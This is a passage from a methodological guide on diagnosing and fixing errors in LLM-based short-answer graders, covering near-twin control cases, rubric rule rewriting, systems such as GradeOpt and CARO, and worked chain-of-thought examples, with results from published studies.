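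Hence the need for control cases, which are answers the grader already marks correctly. The most useful are near-twins of the failures, with almost the same wording and the opposite correct verdict:

| Category (invented example) | Failure | Near-twin as a control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit for a keyword | "Metal is a good conductor, so heat flows quickly from the spoon into your hand." (should fail) | "Metal is a good conductor, so heat flows quickly from your hand into the spoon." (should pass) |
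| Missed paraphrase | "The metal one takes the warmth out of your fingers quicker." (should pass) | "The metal one puts the chill into your fingers quicker." (should fail) |
| Evidence counted twice | "It fizzed and there were bubbles." (should fail) | "It fizzed and it got hot." (should pass) |
| Later contradiction ignored | "Metal takes heat out of your hand faster than wood. Actually no heat moves, the metal is just colder than the room." (should fail) | "I thought the metal was just colder than the room. Actually it takes heat out of your hand faster than wood." (should pass) |

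A rule that makes the grader fail both keyword answers has replaced one mistake with another, because the grader now marks answers down for using the word "conductor". Twins also guard against edits that interfere with one another. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues warn that repairing one type of grading error can increase another. They also show correctly graded answers beside the errors when asking a model for a new rule.

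Near-twins work better than random controls because the harm from an edit is rarely spread evenly. If an edit breaks 3% of verdicts, six random controls have only a 17% chance of including a broken one, and it takes about 100 to reach 95%. But if all 11 broken verdicts are among 60 correct answers that use a scientific term, six controls drawn from those 60 have about a 70% chance of including one.

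The evaluator can look for twins by searching the 352 agreed answers for similar wording with the opposite label. If there are none, the evaluator can easily write one, but an expert should mark it and the grader should get it right before the edit. Estimating how many of the 352 verdicts an edit breaks requires a random sample, because twins are chosen where the edit is most likely to cause errors.

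### Random samples and retrieved examples

Random sampling is also the obvious alternative for choosing the failures themselves. Six errors drawn at random from the 36 invented ones would include the single wrong total one time in six, and at least one of the two ignored contradictions 31% of the time. They would almost always include a keyword error, and usually more than one. A random set reflects how common each error is but can miss rare categories, which choosing one representative per category prevents.

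In software testing, sorting inputs into groups before choosing which to test has often helped only a little. *STADS* (2018) describes an experiment by Duran and Ntafos in which testers who tried at least one input from every group did only slightly better than testers who chose at random. Weyuker and Jeng later found that the result depends on how often the program fails within each group. Those testers were looking for unknown faults, while the evaluator has already found the errors and sorted them by cause, so sorting may help more with graders than these results suggest.

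The two approaches also combine well. After the first two rounds of review, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* selects mainly cases that resemble the known errors, but always adds a few at random.

Another option is to choose new examples for every answer. Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2025), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders*, compared three strategies: no examples, five random graded answers to the same question, and the five graded answers whose embeddings were closest to the answer being marked. They used three public collections of students' short answers and three OpenAI models. The table gives GPT-4o's root mean squared error, a measure of its typical miss that penalises large misses heavily, on a scale of 0 to 100:

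| Collection | No examples | Five random | Five most similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas (data structures) | 20.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| SAF (communication networks) | 26.8 | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| SciEntsBank (science) | 31.8 | 28.0 | 25.2 |

Similar examples beat random ones in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection. The exception was o1-preview on SAF, with an error of 17.5 for similar examples and 16.6 for random ones. The researchers tested that model on only 200 answers per collection, and its overall gain from similarity was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). For GPT-4o, more than half of the total improvement came from having any examples at all. The prompt in this comparison contained no reference answer or rubric, so the examples were the only guide to the marking standard. A grader with written criteria, like the invented one, would probably gain less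 from examples.

Later results for choosing examples by similarity are mixed. In the experiments by Chu, Li and colleagues, grading was 3 points more accurate with similar examples than with random ones in physics, equally accurate in chemistry and 7 points less accurate in teacher education. In *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), where the task was to label sentences as subjective or objective, random examples worked as well as or better than similar ones with all three models tested. For school-leaving essays, *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that similar essays tended to mislead the grader, and that a fixed set of one excellent, one average and one failed essay worked better.

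One possible reason is that similar answers often have the same label. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) points out that when one label is much more common, all the retrieved examples may carry it, and the model may copy it without considering the new text. This seems especially likely with keyword errors. The graded answers closest to "Metal is a good conductor, so heat flows quickly from the spoon into your hand" are likely to be correct ones that mention conductors, and five of those in a row would make the grader more likely to pass this one.

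Retrieval also needs graded answers to each question. A new question on the science test has none yet, but a better rule about keywords can apply from the first answer.

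## Rewriting the grading criteria

Four of the six categories in the invented example call for a change to the criteria, and the largest of these is giving credit for a keyword. In the development case for this category, a student writes that heat flows "from the spoon into your hand". A nearly identical control answer has the heat flowing in the right direction. The new criteria must make the grader fail the first answer and keep passing the second.

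When rewriting criteria, it helps to know whether they cover too little or too much. The rule-learning system in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) adds a new rule for errors that no current rule covers, and adds exceptions to rules that cover too much. The keyword errors need a new rule because the invented criteria don't mention technical terms.

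### The five parts of a rule

A complete rule specifies the grader's mistaken inference, the evidence that earns credit, the boundary between credit and no credit, any exceptions, and which rule takes precedence if two conflict.

| Part | Sentence for the keyword category (invented) | Mistake it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken inference | "A scientific term does not by itself show that the student knows the cause." | Treating "conductor" as an explanation |
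| Evidence that earns credit | "Look for a statement of what happens, and pass the answer if that statement is right, with or without the term." | Failing a correct answer for using a term, or for lacking one |
| Boundary | "Fail the answer if the statement is missing, wrong or the reverse of what happens." | Passing heat that flows the wrong way |
| Exception | "If the question asks only for a term, the term is enough." | Failing "Evaporation" when the question asks what a process is called |
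| Precedence | "If the student gives two conflicting explanations, judge the one the student ends with." | Passing an explanation that the student later takes back |

The precedence sentence is needed for another category of error. A student who writes "Metal takes heat out of your hand faster than wood. Actually no heat moves" has made a correct statement, so the answer would pass under the second sentence in the table alone, even though the experts failed it.

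Explicit wording matters more for models than for people. In *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, graded answers to ten school test questions. On four of the ten, it graded worse with the experts' rubric than with no rubric. Those rubrics were written for human markers and used phrases such as "a thoughtful and thorough examination of the text". Labels matter too. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying criteria without labels can make LLM judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people.

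The same rubric edit can raise one model's agreement with human raters and lower another's. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) added three scored essays and some background to an essay rubric. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order pairs of essays and is 1 if the orders are identical. For word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with the human raters rose from 0.45 to 0.55, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.55 to 0.51. An evaluator therefore has to test each edit on the model that will do the grading.

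Changing one rule at a time makes test results easier to interpret. The prompt-revision instructions in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a study of grammar correction, allow only one change per round, because nobody can tell which of two simultaneous changes caused a result. They also require a prediction of the effect before each test, and they rule out "Fix punctuation" as too vague to be a rule.

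### The keyword rule before and after

The invented prompt's original criteria were:

> Pass an answer that gives the same cause as the reference answer, in any wording. Fail an answer that leaves the cause out or gives a wrong one. Ignore spelling.

The evaluator keeps these sentences and adds:

> A scientific term alone does not show that the student knows the cause. Pass the answer if it correctly states what happens, with or without the term. Fail it if that statement is missing, wrong or reversed. If the question asks only for a term, the term is enough.

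The precedence sentence can wait until the evaluator adds the rule for later contradictions.

In principle, the new text leads to the right verdict on both answers. The development case fails because it reverses the flow of heat, and the control passes because it has the direction right.

The grader may not follow the text, so the evaluator runs it twelve times on each answer. In this invented run, it gets both right every time. It also corrects 11 of the other 13 keyword errors. The remaining two are the true statements that don't explain the effect, such as "Metal is a conductor, which means it lets electricity through". The evaluator adds "or does not explain the effect" to the boundary sentence and runs all the cases again.

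*Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (Pándy, Lakatos and Hajdu, 2025) gives an example of one rule written for one category. A small model answered 497 questions about financial tables and got 199 wrong, and a program sorted these errors into 45 clusters. In the largest, with 34 errors, the model had failed to give a percentage change in percent. Adding one rule about the unit repaired 90.9% of that cluster and raised overall accuracy from 60.0% to 64.6%.

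That overall gain is only 23 questions, although the rule fixed about 31 in the cluster. At least seven answers elsewhere must therefore have gone from right to wrong, because of either the rule or ordinary variation between runs. The researchers also measured the gain on the same questions that supplied the errors, so accuracy on new questions could be lower.

### GradeOpt and pooled errors

Several systems now automate the whole cycle of grading, diagnosis and rewriting. *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes GradeOpt, which uses three copies of a model. A grader marks a batch of 64 answers. A reflector takes up to eight of the errors at a time, explains each one and suggests changes. A refiner then rewrites the prompt. GradeOpt tests the new versions on held-back answers, keeps the best four and repeats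 the process. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) takes a similar approach to essays, using 200 essays scored by humans.

GradeOpt never edits the question, the key concept or the scoring rubric, since experts wrote them. It puts everything it learns into a separate list of "adaptation rules" at the end.

With GPT-4o in all three roles, GradeOpt raised average kappa on eight questions about teaching mathematics from 0.43 to 0.68. APO, an earlier prompt optimizer not designed for grading, reached 0.63, so most of the improvement did not depend on GradeOpt's own additions.

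The learned rules carried over unevenly to answers from a new national sample of teachers. On one question, kappa was 0.52 with the learned rules and 0.49 with the original rubric. On another, it was 0.70 with the learned rules and 0.59 with the original rubric. Further training on 100 newly labelled answers to the first question raised kappa on that question to 0.64.

GradeOpt pools its errors, so the reflector may receive answers that were scored too low alongside answers that were scored too high. It has to address both with a single set of suggestions. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues argue that this often produces a vague compromise, which they call rule dilution.

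### Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization

Their alternative, Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization (CARO), treats each wrong cell of the confusion matrix as a separate category. All the answers that deserve 0 but get 1 form one category, for example, and all those that deserve 2 but get 1 form another. One round works as follows:

1. The grader marks a batch of answers, and the program finds the four most common types of error.
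2. For each type, a reflector studies some of the wrongly graded answers with the grader's reasoning. For contrast, it also sees correctly graded answers with each of the two scores involved. It gets the full confusion matrix as well, explains the cause and proposes a fix.
3. A refiner turns each diagnosis into two or three rules. It knows which other types of error are under repair, so that it can avoid wording that would make them worse.
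4. The program also produces one merged set of rules. The most common error gets first priority and the most detailed rules, the others get a sentence each, and tie-breakers settle conflicts.
5. Each set of rules, single or merged, gives a new candidate prompt. The program keeps four candidates, with a bonus for those that address different errors.

After at most six rounds, CARO chooses the candidate with the highest kappa on a held-back tenth of the data.

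The paper gives an example from a task in which teachers comment on a student's work with ratios. In a batch of 64 answers, the grader made 42 errors, and in every one the score was too high. In 25 of these, it gave a 1 to an answer that deserved a 0. The reflector found that the grader was treating phrases like "some understanding" as analysis. The first-priority rule therefore gives 0 to vague acknowledgement that cites nothing specific from the student's work. A lower-priority rule gives 1 for describing the student's procedure and 2 for explicit proportional reasoning with evidence.

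The tie-breaker in this example is flawed because it gives some answers no obvious way to earn 1. An answer that is too vague for the first rule but mentions a correct calculation gets 0 unless it explains why the calculation shows proportional understanding, and an answer that explains this seems to deserve 2.

#### The misconfidence formula

The correct answers that CARO shows the reflector for contrast are ones the grader nearly got wrong. To find them, CARO uses the probability P that the grader assigned to the score it gave:

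misconfidence of a correct grade = −log P(score given)

A grade given with probability 0.99 has a misconfidence of 0.01, while one given with probability 0.55 has 0.60. High values therefore pick out borderline answers. Wrong grades have a different formula:

misconfidence of a wrong grade = | log P(score given) / log P(right score) |

CARO builds its next batch from answers similar in meaning to those with the highest values.

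The measure comes from Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Misconfidence-based Demonstration Selection for LLM In-Context Learning*, who used it to choose examples for prompts. They divided the probabilities themselves, which gives the highest values to the most confident mistakes. Dividing the logarithms reverses that order, as two hypothetical grades show:

| Wrong grade | P(score given) | P(right score) | Ratio of probabilities | Ratio of logarithms |
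| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident mistake | 0.95 | 0.04 | 24 | 0.02 |
| Near tie | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 0.87 |

The formula in GradeOpt's paper also uses logarithms, although the paper says a high value indicates a confident mistake. If the software follows the published formula, both systems concentrate on near ties. That fits CARO's stated aim of working on cases where the rubric is most ambiguous. But the systems would seldom start a new batch with systematic errors, such as the invented keyword errors that the grader repeats on nearly every run.

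#### Results

Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues compared CARO with GradeOpt and with the experts' unedited rubric on 24 grading tasks, using GPT-4o-mini in every role. The table gives average kappa on test answers over three runs:

| Data set | Answers | Unedited rubric | GradeOpt | CARO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-school physics (11 yes/no criteria) | 252 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Teacher education (8 tasks, scores 0–2) | 224–236 per task | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
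| Elementary science (5 tasks, scores 0–4) | 199–434 per task | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Average | | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

CARO also needed about 8,000 model calls per task, compared with GradeOpt's 40,000.

Average accuracy rose from 51% with the unedited rubric to 70% with GradeOpt and 78% with CARO, but accuracy can mislead when nearly all the answers have the same label. On one physics criterion where this was the case, CARO was right 90% of the time and GradeOpt only 27%, yet both had a kappa of about zero.

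The choice of model mattered at least as much as the method. On the same 252 physics answers, GPT-4o had an average kappa of 0.52 with the unedited rubric and 0.66 with GradeOpt. The weaker model with CARO did only slightly better than GPT-4o with the unedited rubric. Both models are now old, and these experiments don't measure how much a current model would gain.

The clearest support for treating errors separately is that the winning prompt came from single-category rules in about 93% of the 72 runs, which works out to 67. Part of this lead comes from having more candidates, since up to four single-category prompts compete with each merged one. If all five were equally good, a single-category prompt would win 80% of the time. But the yes/no criteria have only two types of error, so at most two single-category prompts compete with each merged one, and they still won 31 of 33 runs. The held-back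 data contained only 20 to 43 answers per task, so many of these wins may have been narrow.

The result favours adding rules for one category at a time, but a winning prompt can contain rules for several categories, added in different rounds.

CARO's categories are also much broader than an error taxonomy's. A pass/fail grader can make only two kinds of error, false passes and false fails, so CARO would group all 23 invented false passes together, including keyword errors, double-counted evidence and the wrong total. Its results support separating errors by the scores involved, but don't test separating them by cause.

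### How one repair creates the next error

One of the elementary science tasks is to explain how a falcon sees a pigeon. A full explanation has four steps: light travels to the pigeon, the light reflects off it, the reflected light enters the falcon's eyes, and the brain processes the image. An answer scores 2 if it has one or two of these steps and 1 if it has no accurate step.

At first the grader gave almost no credit for partial explanations. It scored 24 answers as 1 when they deserved 2, which made up more than half of its errors, and its kappa was 0.02. CARO added a rule that an answer with "at least one correct element" scores 2 unless it contains entirely irrelevant information. By the second round, only 4 of these errors were left and kappa was 0.49, but the grader was now too lenient and scored 9 answers as 2 when they deserved 1.

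The new rule defined what earned credit but not what fell short of it. CARO then added that vague statements about "seeing" that don't mention the path of the light should stay at 1. This cut the new errors from 9 to 5 without bringing back the old ones, and kappa rose to 0.55. The first rule also had no upper limit, since an answer with all four steps also contains at least one correct element. That may be one reason the grader misgraded every answer that deserved a 3 until the fourth round.

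Overcorrection can also make a grader worse. Wang, Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.4 study a smaller model's grading errors and revise the instructions for writing its rubrics. This improved agreement in 27 of 30 cases. One exception was a question graded on how critical a stance the student takes. The revised rubric reduced the number of 0s marked as 1 from 51 to 9 but increased the number of 1s marked as 0 from 11 to 82.

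Rules written for separate purposes can also interfere with each other. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example had written the keyword rule as "Fail an answer that describes a different process from the reference answer". One question asks how to show that a liquid is acidic, and the reference answer is to use litmus paper. A student who suggests adding baking soda and watching for fizz is right, but the rule would fail that answer, adding an error to the category of rejected alternative methods. The rule would avoid this problem if it failed only answers that describe a *wrong* process.

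Rereading the rules may not reveal such a problem. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, describes a case from AI-written code in which one rule silently overrode an earlier decision. Two models compared the wording of the two rules five times each and never noticed the conflict, but running the test case saved with the earlier decision exposed it immediately. Mitsui found too few such conflicts to estimate how common they are, but every failure to follow a written rule occurred because the rule left its scope open and the model chose one.

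CARO's reflector relies on the weaker kind of check. In the printed example about ratios, its output includes the claim that its fix "Will not increase other error modes", but this is only a prediction based on the rules. An evaluator should rerun every development case and control after each edit, including those for categories already repaired.

Adding rules doesn't necessarily reduce errors. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), models wrote fill-in-the-gap test questions under a growing list of rules. Adding ten rules in one round lowered the success rate from 92.7% to 91%. Later rules against accepting too many answers reduced that fault from 8 cases to 3, while cases of missing answers rose from 2 or 3 to 4, though these counts are tiny. A stronger model reached 96.7% under the same rules, which suggests that the weaker model was limited partly by its ability. In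 *SAGE* (2026), a prompt that kept gaining rules grew to about 12,000 tokens and did poorly on new data.

### Asking experts what the rubric means

Sometimes the errors fit several readings of the rubric, so they can't show which rule is right on their own. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes GradeHITL, a system that adds a step in which the model generates questions about the rubric, such as what a term means or whether a particular phrase is enough to meet a requirement. The system prioritizes questions about answers that the grader was unsure how to mark, and passes the most important ones to a grading expert. Another language model answers the rest to limit the expert's workload.

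GradeHITL then tests each question-answer pair on labelled data and discards those that lead to wrong grades. A trained selector chooses two of the remaining pairs to show the reflector, and the rewriting continues as in GradeOpt.

On six of the teacher-education questions, average kappa was 0.67 with GradeHITL and 0.60 with GradeOpt. With randomly selected pairs it was about 0.63, so more than half of the gain came from the selector. Each test set had only about 46 answers, and the experiment doesn't show how much the expert contributed, because it didn't include a version in which a model answered every question.

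GradeHITL's filter also throws away an expert's correct explanation of the rubric if the explanation lowers agreement with the labels. The fault might be in the labels, or in how the grader applied the advice.

For the invented grader, with six categories, it would be simpler to ask a teacher directly. For example, the new keyword rule doesn't clearly settle whether "Metal is a good conductor of heat" deserves a pass when the student never says which way the heat flows, so the evaluator could ask the teacher about that answer.

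### When a rule changes what the grader measures

A serious objection to all these methods is that a new rule can raise agreement with the experts while making the grader measure something else. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates the danger with simulated data on 120 learners of English who write to a professor to ask for more time. The models give longer messages higher scores and the human raters do not, yet the models' scores still meet the usual thresholds for agreement. The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often.

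A rule from GradeOpt's case study may be a real example. Teachers saw a student's work on shadows and had to say what the student probably understood about how an object's height relates to its shadow's length. One teacher answered that the proportions were equal because the time and the angle of the sun were the same. Experts scored this answer 2, but the grader scored it 1, partly because the answer cited no evidence from the student's work. GradeOpt then added a rule that such an explanation scores 2 "even if it lacks specific evidence from the student's work".

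The teacher's answer explains the mathematics but doesn't mention the student. The experts may have read it generously or made a mistake. The rule applies their decision to every similar answer, and could turn a test of how well teachers interpret students' work into a test of whether they understand proportions. GradeOpt doesn't change the expert rubric, to avoid distorting it, but an added rule can distort the grading just as much.

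The question about critical stance raises the same problem. Wang, Xia and colleagues think the revised rubric replaced an overall judgment with a count of required elements. They noticed the change because it lowered agreement. If the count had happened to match the experts' marks, it would have looked like an improvement.

*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) notes that human markers also revise their rubrics when unexpected kinds of answer appear. A rule that writes down one of the markers' shared conventions brings the grader closer to the intended standard. Huynh and colleagues point out that people and models may need different instructions to apply the same standard. The wording can therefore change a great deal without changing what the grader measures.

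The evaluator can test whether experts already follow the new rule by writing pairs of answers that differ only in the feature the rule mentions and having experts grade them without seeing the rule. For the GradeOpt rule, one answer would explain the proportions and cite the student's work, and the other would give only the explanation. If experts give both a 2, the rule describes their existing standard, but if they give the second a lower score, the rule has changed that standard.

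The same test catches rules that work only by coincidence. In the invented example, "Fail any answer of fewer than five words" would correct the grade for "Because of conduction." But it would also fail "Metal steals heat faster", a four-word answer that a teacher would pass.

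## Writing chain-of-thought examples from failed cases

Under the new keyword rule in the invented example, the grader should pass a correct statement "with or without the term". The evaluator reruns the grader on the nine missed paraphrases with this rule. It still fails all nine, so the evaluator writes a worked example.

### When to add a rule and when to add an example

A rule is a good fix when the grader errs because the prompt lacks a standard that can be stated in a sentence. For example, "Two descriptions of the same evidence count once" is short, applies to topics the evaluator never thought of, and is easy for a teacher to check. A worked example is better when the grader already has the standard but misapplies it, or when the standard is hard to define. For instance, a few marked answers can show how far a student's wording may stray from the reference answer, which no short rule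 can specify.

An example has many incidental features, and the grader may mistakenly rely on one of them. After seeing a correct answer about warm fingers, it might start passing any answer that mentions fingers.

Examples also take up space in the prompt. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, asked five open models to rate the reading level of texts, giving them up to three labelled texts per level. For a collection of schoolbooks covering 13 grades, that meant up to 39 example texts. On WeeBit, which contains short texts, the average correlation with the correct levels rose from 0.55 with no examples to 0.64 with three per level. On Newsela, whose articles are several times longer, it fell from 0.80 to 0.75, perhaps partly because some prompts had no room left for the whole article. A grader of long transcripts may therefore do better with a rule, or with an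 example that includes only the relevant passage.

### Evidence, rule, score

*A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses* (Cohn, Hutchins and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple template for the reasoning in its examples. Each example quotes the student's answer as evidence, cites the part of the rubric that applies, and then gives the score. The quotation ties the reasoning to what the student wrote, and the cited rubric rule connects the answer to others on different topics.

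Here is the failed case from the missed-paraphrase category in this form (invented):

> Question: Why does a metal spoon feel colder than a wooden spoon in the same room?
>
> Student's answer: "The metal one takes the warmth out of your fingers quicker."
>
> Evidence: The student writes that metal "takes the warmth out of your fingers quicker".
>
> Rule: Pass an answer that gives the same cause as the reference answer, in any wording. Warmth leaving the fingers is heat leaving the hand, and "quicker" compares metal with wood.
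>
> Verdict: PASS

The grader originally failed this answer because it "does not mention heat transfer". The sentence about warmth leaving the fingers corrects that mistake. A reasoning step that only repeated the rule would not supply the connection the grader had missed.

The control case gets the same treatment (also invented):

> Student's answer: "The metal one puts the chill into your fingers quicker."
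>
> Evidence: The student writes that metal "puts the chill into your fingers quicker".
>
> Rule: Fail an answer if its statement of what happens is reversed. Here something passes from the spoon into the hand, but heat passes from the hand into the spoon.
>
> Verdict: FAIL

Without the control, the grader might pass answers because of their casual wording. The two answers have the same tone and length and share most of their words, so only the direction of heat flow can explain the different verdicts. Cohn and colleagues likewise included at least one credited and one uncredited answer for every point in the rubric.

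The order of the examples may matter too. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, very good or very bad reference essays pulled the grader's scores towards whichever essay it had seen last. An evaluator can check for this by reordering the examples and running the grader again.

A model can draft the reasoning, as one did for Chu and colleagues' boundary pairs, but an expert should read the draft before it goes into the prompt.

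### GPT-4 and the runoff diagram

Cohn and colleagues used such examples in an early form of error-driven tuning. They had GPT-4 score science answers from a study of 270 pupils at an American middle school. The pupils looked at a fictitious student's diagram of what happens to rainwater, with arrows for rainfall, absorption and runoff. The diagram had two mistakes. The runoff arrow pointed uphill, and the absorption arrow was larger than the rainfall arrow, which would mean that more water soaked in than fell.

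Question 1 asked what the sizes of the arrows meant and was worth one point. Question 2 asked for two things the diagram did well, and Question 3 for two things to change. Questions 2 and 3 each gave two points for naming the right features and two for explaining the science behind them.

The procedure went as follows:

1. Two researchers independently scored a random fifth of the answers and discussed their disagreements. They repeated this until kappa was above 0.7 for every point in the rubric, and one of them then scored the rest.
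2. They set aside a fifth of the answers as a test set and chose four or five of the others per question as examples. Some were answers on which they had agreed. Others illustrated disagreements that had come up repeatedly, because the researchers expected GPT-4 to have trouble in the same places.
3. They ran this prompt on the remaining answers, about 43 for every example in the prompt. For each point in the rubric, they checked whether GPT-4 was mostly too generous or too harsh, and then looked for common causes.
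4. They took one case of the most frequent error, corrected the reasoning and added the case to the prompt.

For the direction of the runoff arrow in Question 3, false passes outnumbered false fails by five to two. In more than half of the false passes, GPT-4 gave the point to pupils who wrote that the arrows should change direction, although only the runoff arrow was wrong.

The paper also describes a different way of choosing cases for Questions 2 and 3: finding the smallest number that covered all of GPT-4's reasoning errors and kept the scores balanced. The two descriptions may be compatible, since one case for each of the four points in Question 3 would account for the four examples the researchers added there. They added five for Question 2 and eight for Question 1, where GPT-4 made so few mistakes that they used all of them.

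People have also corrected models' reasoning outside grading. For *FLEx* (2026), annotators studied a model's reasoning on training questions it got wrong and wrote explanations that addressed those mistakes.

### Gains and losses on the test set

The table shows agreement with the human scores on the test set, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. For scores out of one point, this is the same as ordinary kappa.

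| Cohn and colleagues | No examples | Examples with scores only | Examples with reasoning | Failed cases added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q1 arrow size | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Q2 arrow direction | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Q2 arrow direction, science | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Q2 arrow size | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Q2 arrow size, science | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
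| *Q2 total* | *0.65* | *0.55* | *0.80* | *0.87* |
| Q3 runoff direction | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Q3 runoff direction, science | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Q3 arrow size | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Q3 arrow size, science | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| *Q3 total* | *0.85* | *0.87* | *0.79* | *0.90* |

Adding the failed cases to examples that already had reasoning raised kappa in eight of the eleven rows. Kappa rose from 0.65 to 0.83 for arrow size in Question 3 and from 0.80 to 0.87 for the Question 2 total. It fell in two rows, from 0.84 to 0.75 for runoff direction in Question 3 and from 0.41 to 0.30 for the science of arrow direction in Question 2.

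The fall for runoff direction is awkward because the researchers use this point to illustrate their method. But the published accuracies fit a test set of about 53 answers, so the fall amounts to about two more mistakes. For the science of arrow direction, GPT-4 got one more answer right even though kappa fell. Kappa is very sensitive there, probably because few pupils earned the point. The gains are also small, since the rise from 0.65 to 0.83 corresponds to about four answers.

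Some of the gains only made up for earlier losses. On the science of arrow size in Question 3, GPT-4 scored every test answer correctly when the examples had no reasoning. Kappa dropped to 0.64 when the researchers added reasoning, then returned to 1.00 when they added examples written from failed cases. The final prompt did better than the examples without reasoning in six rows and worse in four. It also contained about two or three times as many examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of correcting errors from the effect of having more examples.

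### Keyword cues and an ambiguous question

A member of the team who hadn't written the rubric or scored any answers reviewed the 22 remaining disagreements and agreed with GPT-4 on three of them. The researchers attribute the others partly to reasoning that had become too detailed, which led GPT-4 to treat particular words as cues. It took "because" as a sign of scientific reasoning and "arrow size" as a sign that the pupil had applied the idea correctly. It also failed to recognise "run off" as "runoff".

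Corrected examples can therefore lead the grader to give credit for a keyword, the fault behind the largest category in the invented example. One way to guard against this is to use any quoted word in both a passing and a failing answer. In the two spoon examples, "quicker" appears in both answers, so the grader can't use it as a cue.

The other diagnosis concerns Question 2, which was also the hardest for the human scorers. They needed three rounds of scoring and discussion to agree on it, compared with one for Question 3. One pupil wrote that an arrow represented "the amount of absorption". This shows some understanding of arrow size, but the researchers gave no point because the question asked what the diagram did well, and the absorption arrow was one of its mistakes. GPT-4 gave the point to several such answers. When the researchers added corrected reasoning, GPT-4 began to misjudge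 other answers it had previously scored correctly.

They concluded that both the question and its rubric needed rewriting. They had deliberately left the rubric unchanged while adding cases, but a rule such as "Give no credit for praising a part of the diagram that is wrong" might have worked better here. An example shows which side of the line one answer falls on, and the grader has to infer the rest of the line, which is hard if the experts took three rounds to draw it.

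Examples worked better on a clearly defined mistake. In Question 3, GPT-4 often used the same evidence to award two different points, like the invented grader that counts fizzing and bubbles as two signs. The corrected cases largely stopped this.

### CoTAL: one failed case and written guidelines

Because the longer prompts seemed to cause overfitting, Cohn, T S and colleagues (2025), in *CoTAL*, changed the method by adding only one failed case, aimed at the most persistent error, and giving GPT-4 a list of guidelines alongside the examples. One guideline was to ignore the order in which pupils listed their answers. The reasoning in the examples could cite the guidelines as well as the rubric, so each example also showed how to apply a guideline.

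When a rubric has several requirements, their template includes a separate quotation for each. In one task, a fictitious pupil called Morgan tests two schoolyard designs under different amounts of rain, and full marks require saying both that the rainfall differed and that this makes the comparison unfair. The example quotes "different inches of rainfall" for the first requirement and "it is not equal or fair" for the second, then gives a score of 4.

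The researchers tested CoTAL on three tasks with answers from 175 pupils, comparing it with a prompt that had no examples:

| Task in *CoTAL* | Kappa without examples | Kappa with CoTAL | Failed case added? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State rules for absorption and runoff (average of nine points) | 0.826 | 0.916 | Yes |
| Find five errors in a program (average of five points) | 0.567 | 0.706 | No |
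| Judge whether Morgan's tests are fair (one score, 0–4) | 0.970 | 0.965 | Yes |

The paper's largest reported improvement, 38.9%, is for the total score on the programming task. GPT-4's limit on prompt length left no room for a failed case in that task's prompt, so the improvement came from the other parts of the method.

The clearest evidence for including a failed case in the prompt comes from the task about Morgan's tests. GPT-4 had not connected pupils' remarks about "cost" and "accessible squares" with the design constraints in the rubric. With one corrected case in the prompt, its mistakes on the 32 test answers fell from four to two, which is encouraging but a difference of only two answers. Kappa still fell slightly because one of the two remaining wrong scores was off by more than one point.

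### Examples in newer graders

GPT-4 is now an old model, and experiments from 2026 show mixed results on how much examples help. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had four small models check chatbot replies against five regulatory criteria, such as privacy and human oversight. Five marked examples per criterion raised agreement with Dussert's own labels by 11.8 points for Gemma 3 4B, 8.3 for Phi-4-mini and 5.1 for Mistral 7B.

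For the fourth model, Qwen3 1.7B, overall agreement fell by 0.2 points, but it rose by 43.7 points on prompt injection, where a reply obeys instructions that an attacker has slipped in, and fell by 30 points on human oversight. With no more than ten cases per criterion, Dussert puts the margin of error for a single criterion at close to 30 points, so even these large changes are uncertain. They are still a good reason to check each criterion separately after adding examples.

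The effect of examples also varies among current commercial models. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can replace a human annotator. One of three human labels on each item was replaced with the model's label, and the model passed if agreement among the three labels did not fall by more than a small margin. Adding random examples to the prompt raised the number of datasets on which Gemini 3.1 Pro passed from 13 to 16 out of 20. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the number fell from 7 to 5 out of 17, and for GPT-5.6 Terra it stayed at 7. Across all models, the pass rate was 37.3% without examples and 35.3% with them. A pass-or-fail test can miss small improvements, but based on these results, it isn't safe to assume that examples help a strong model.

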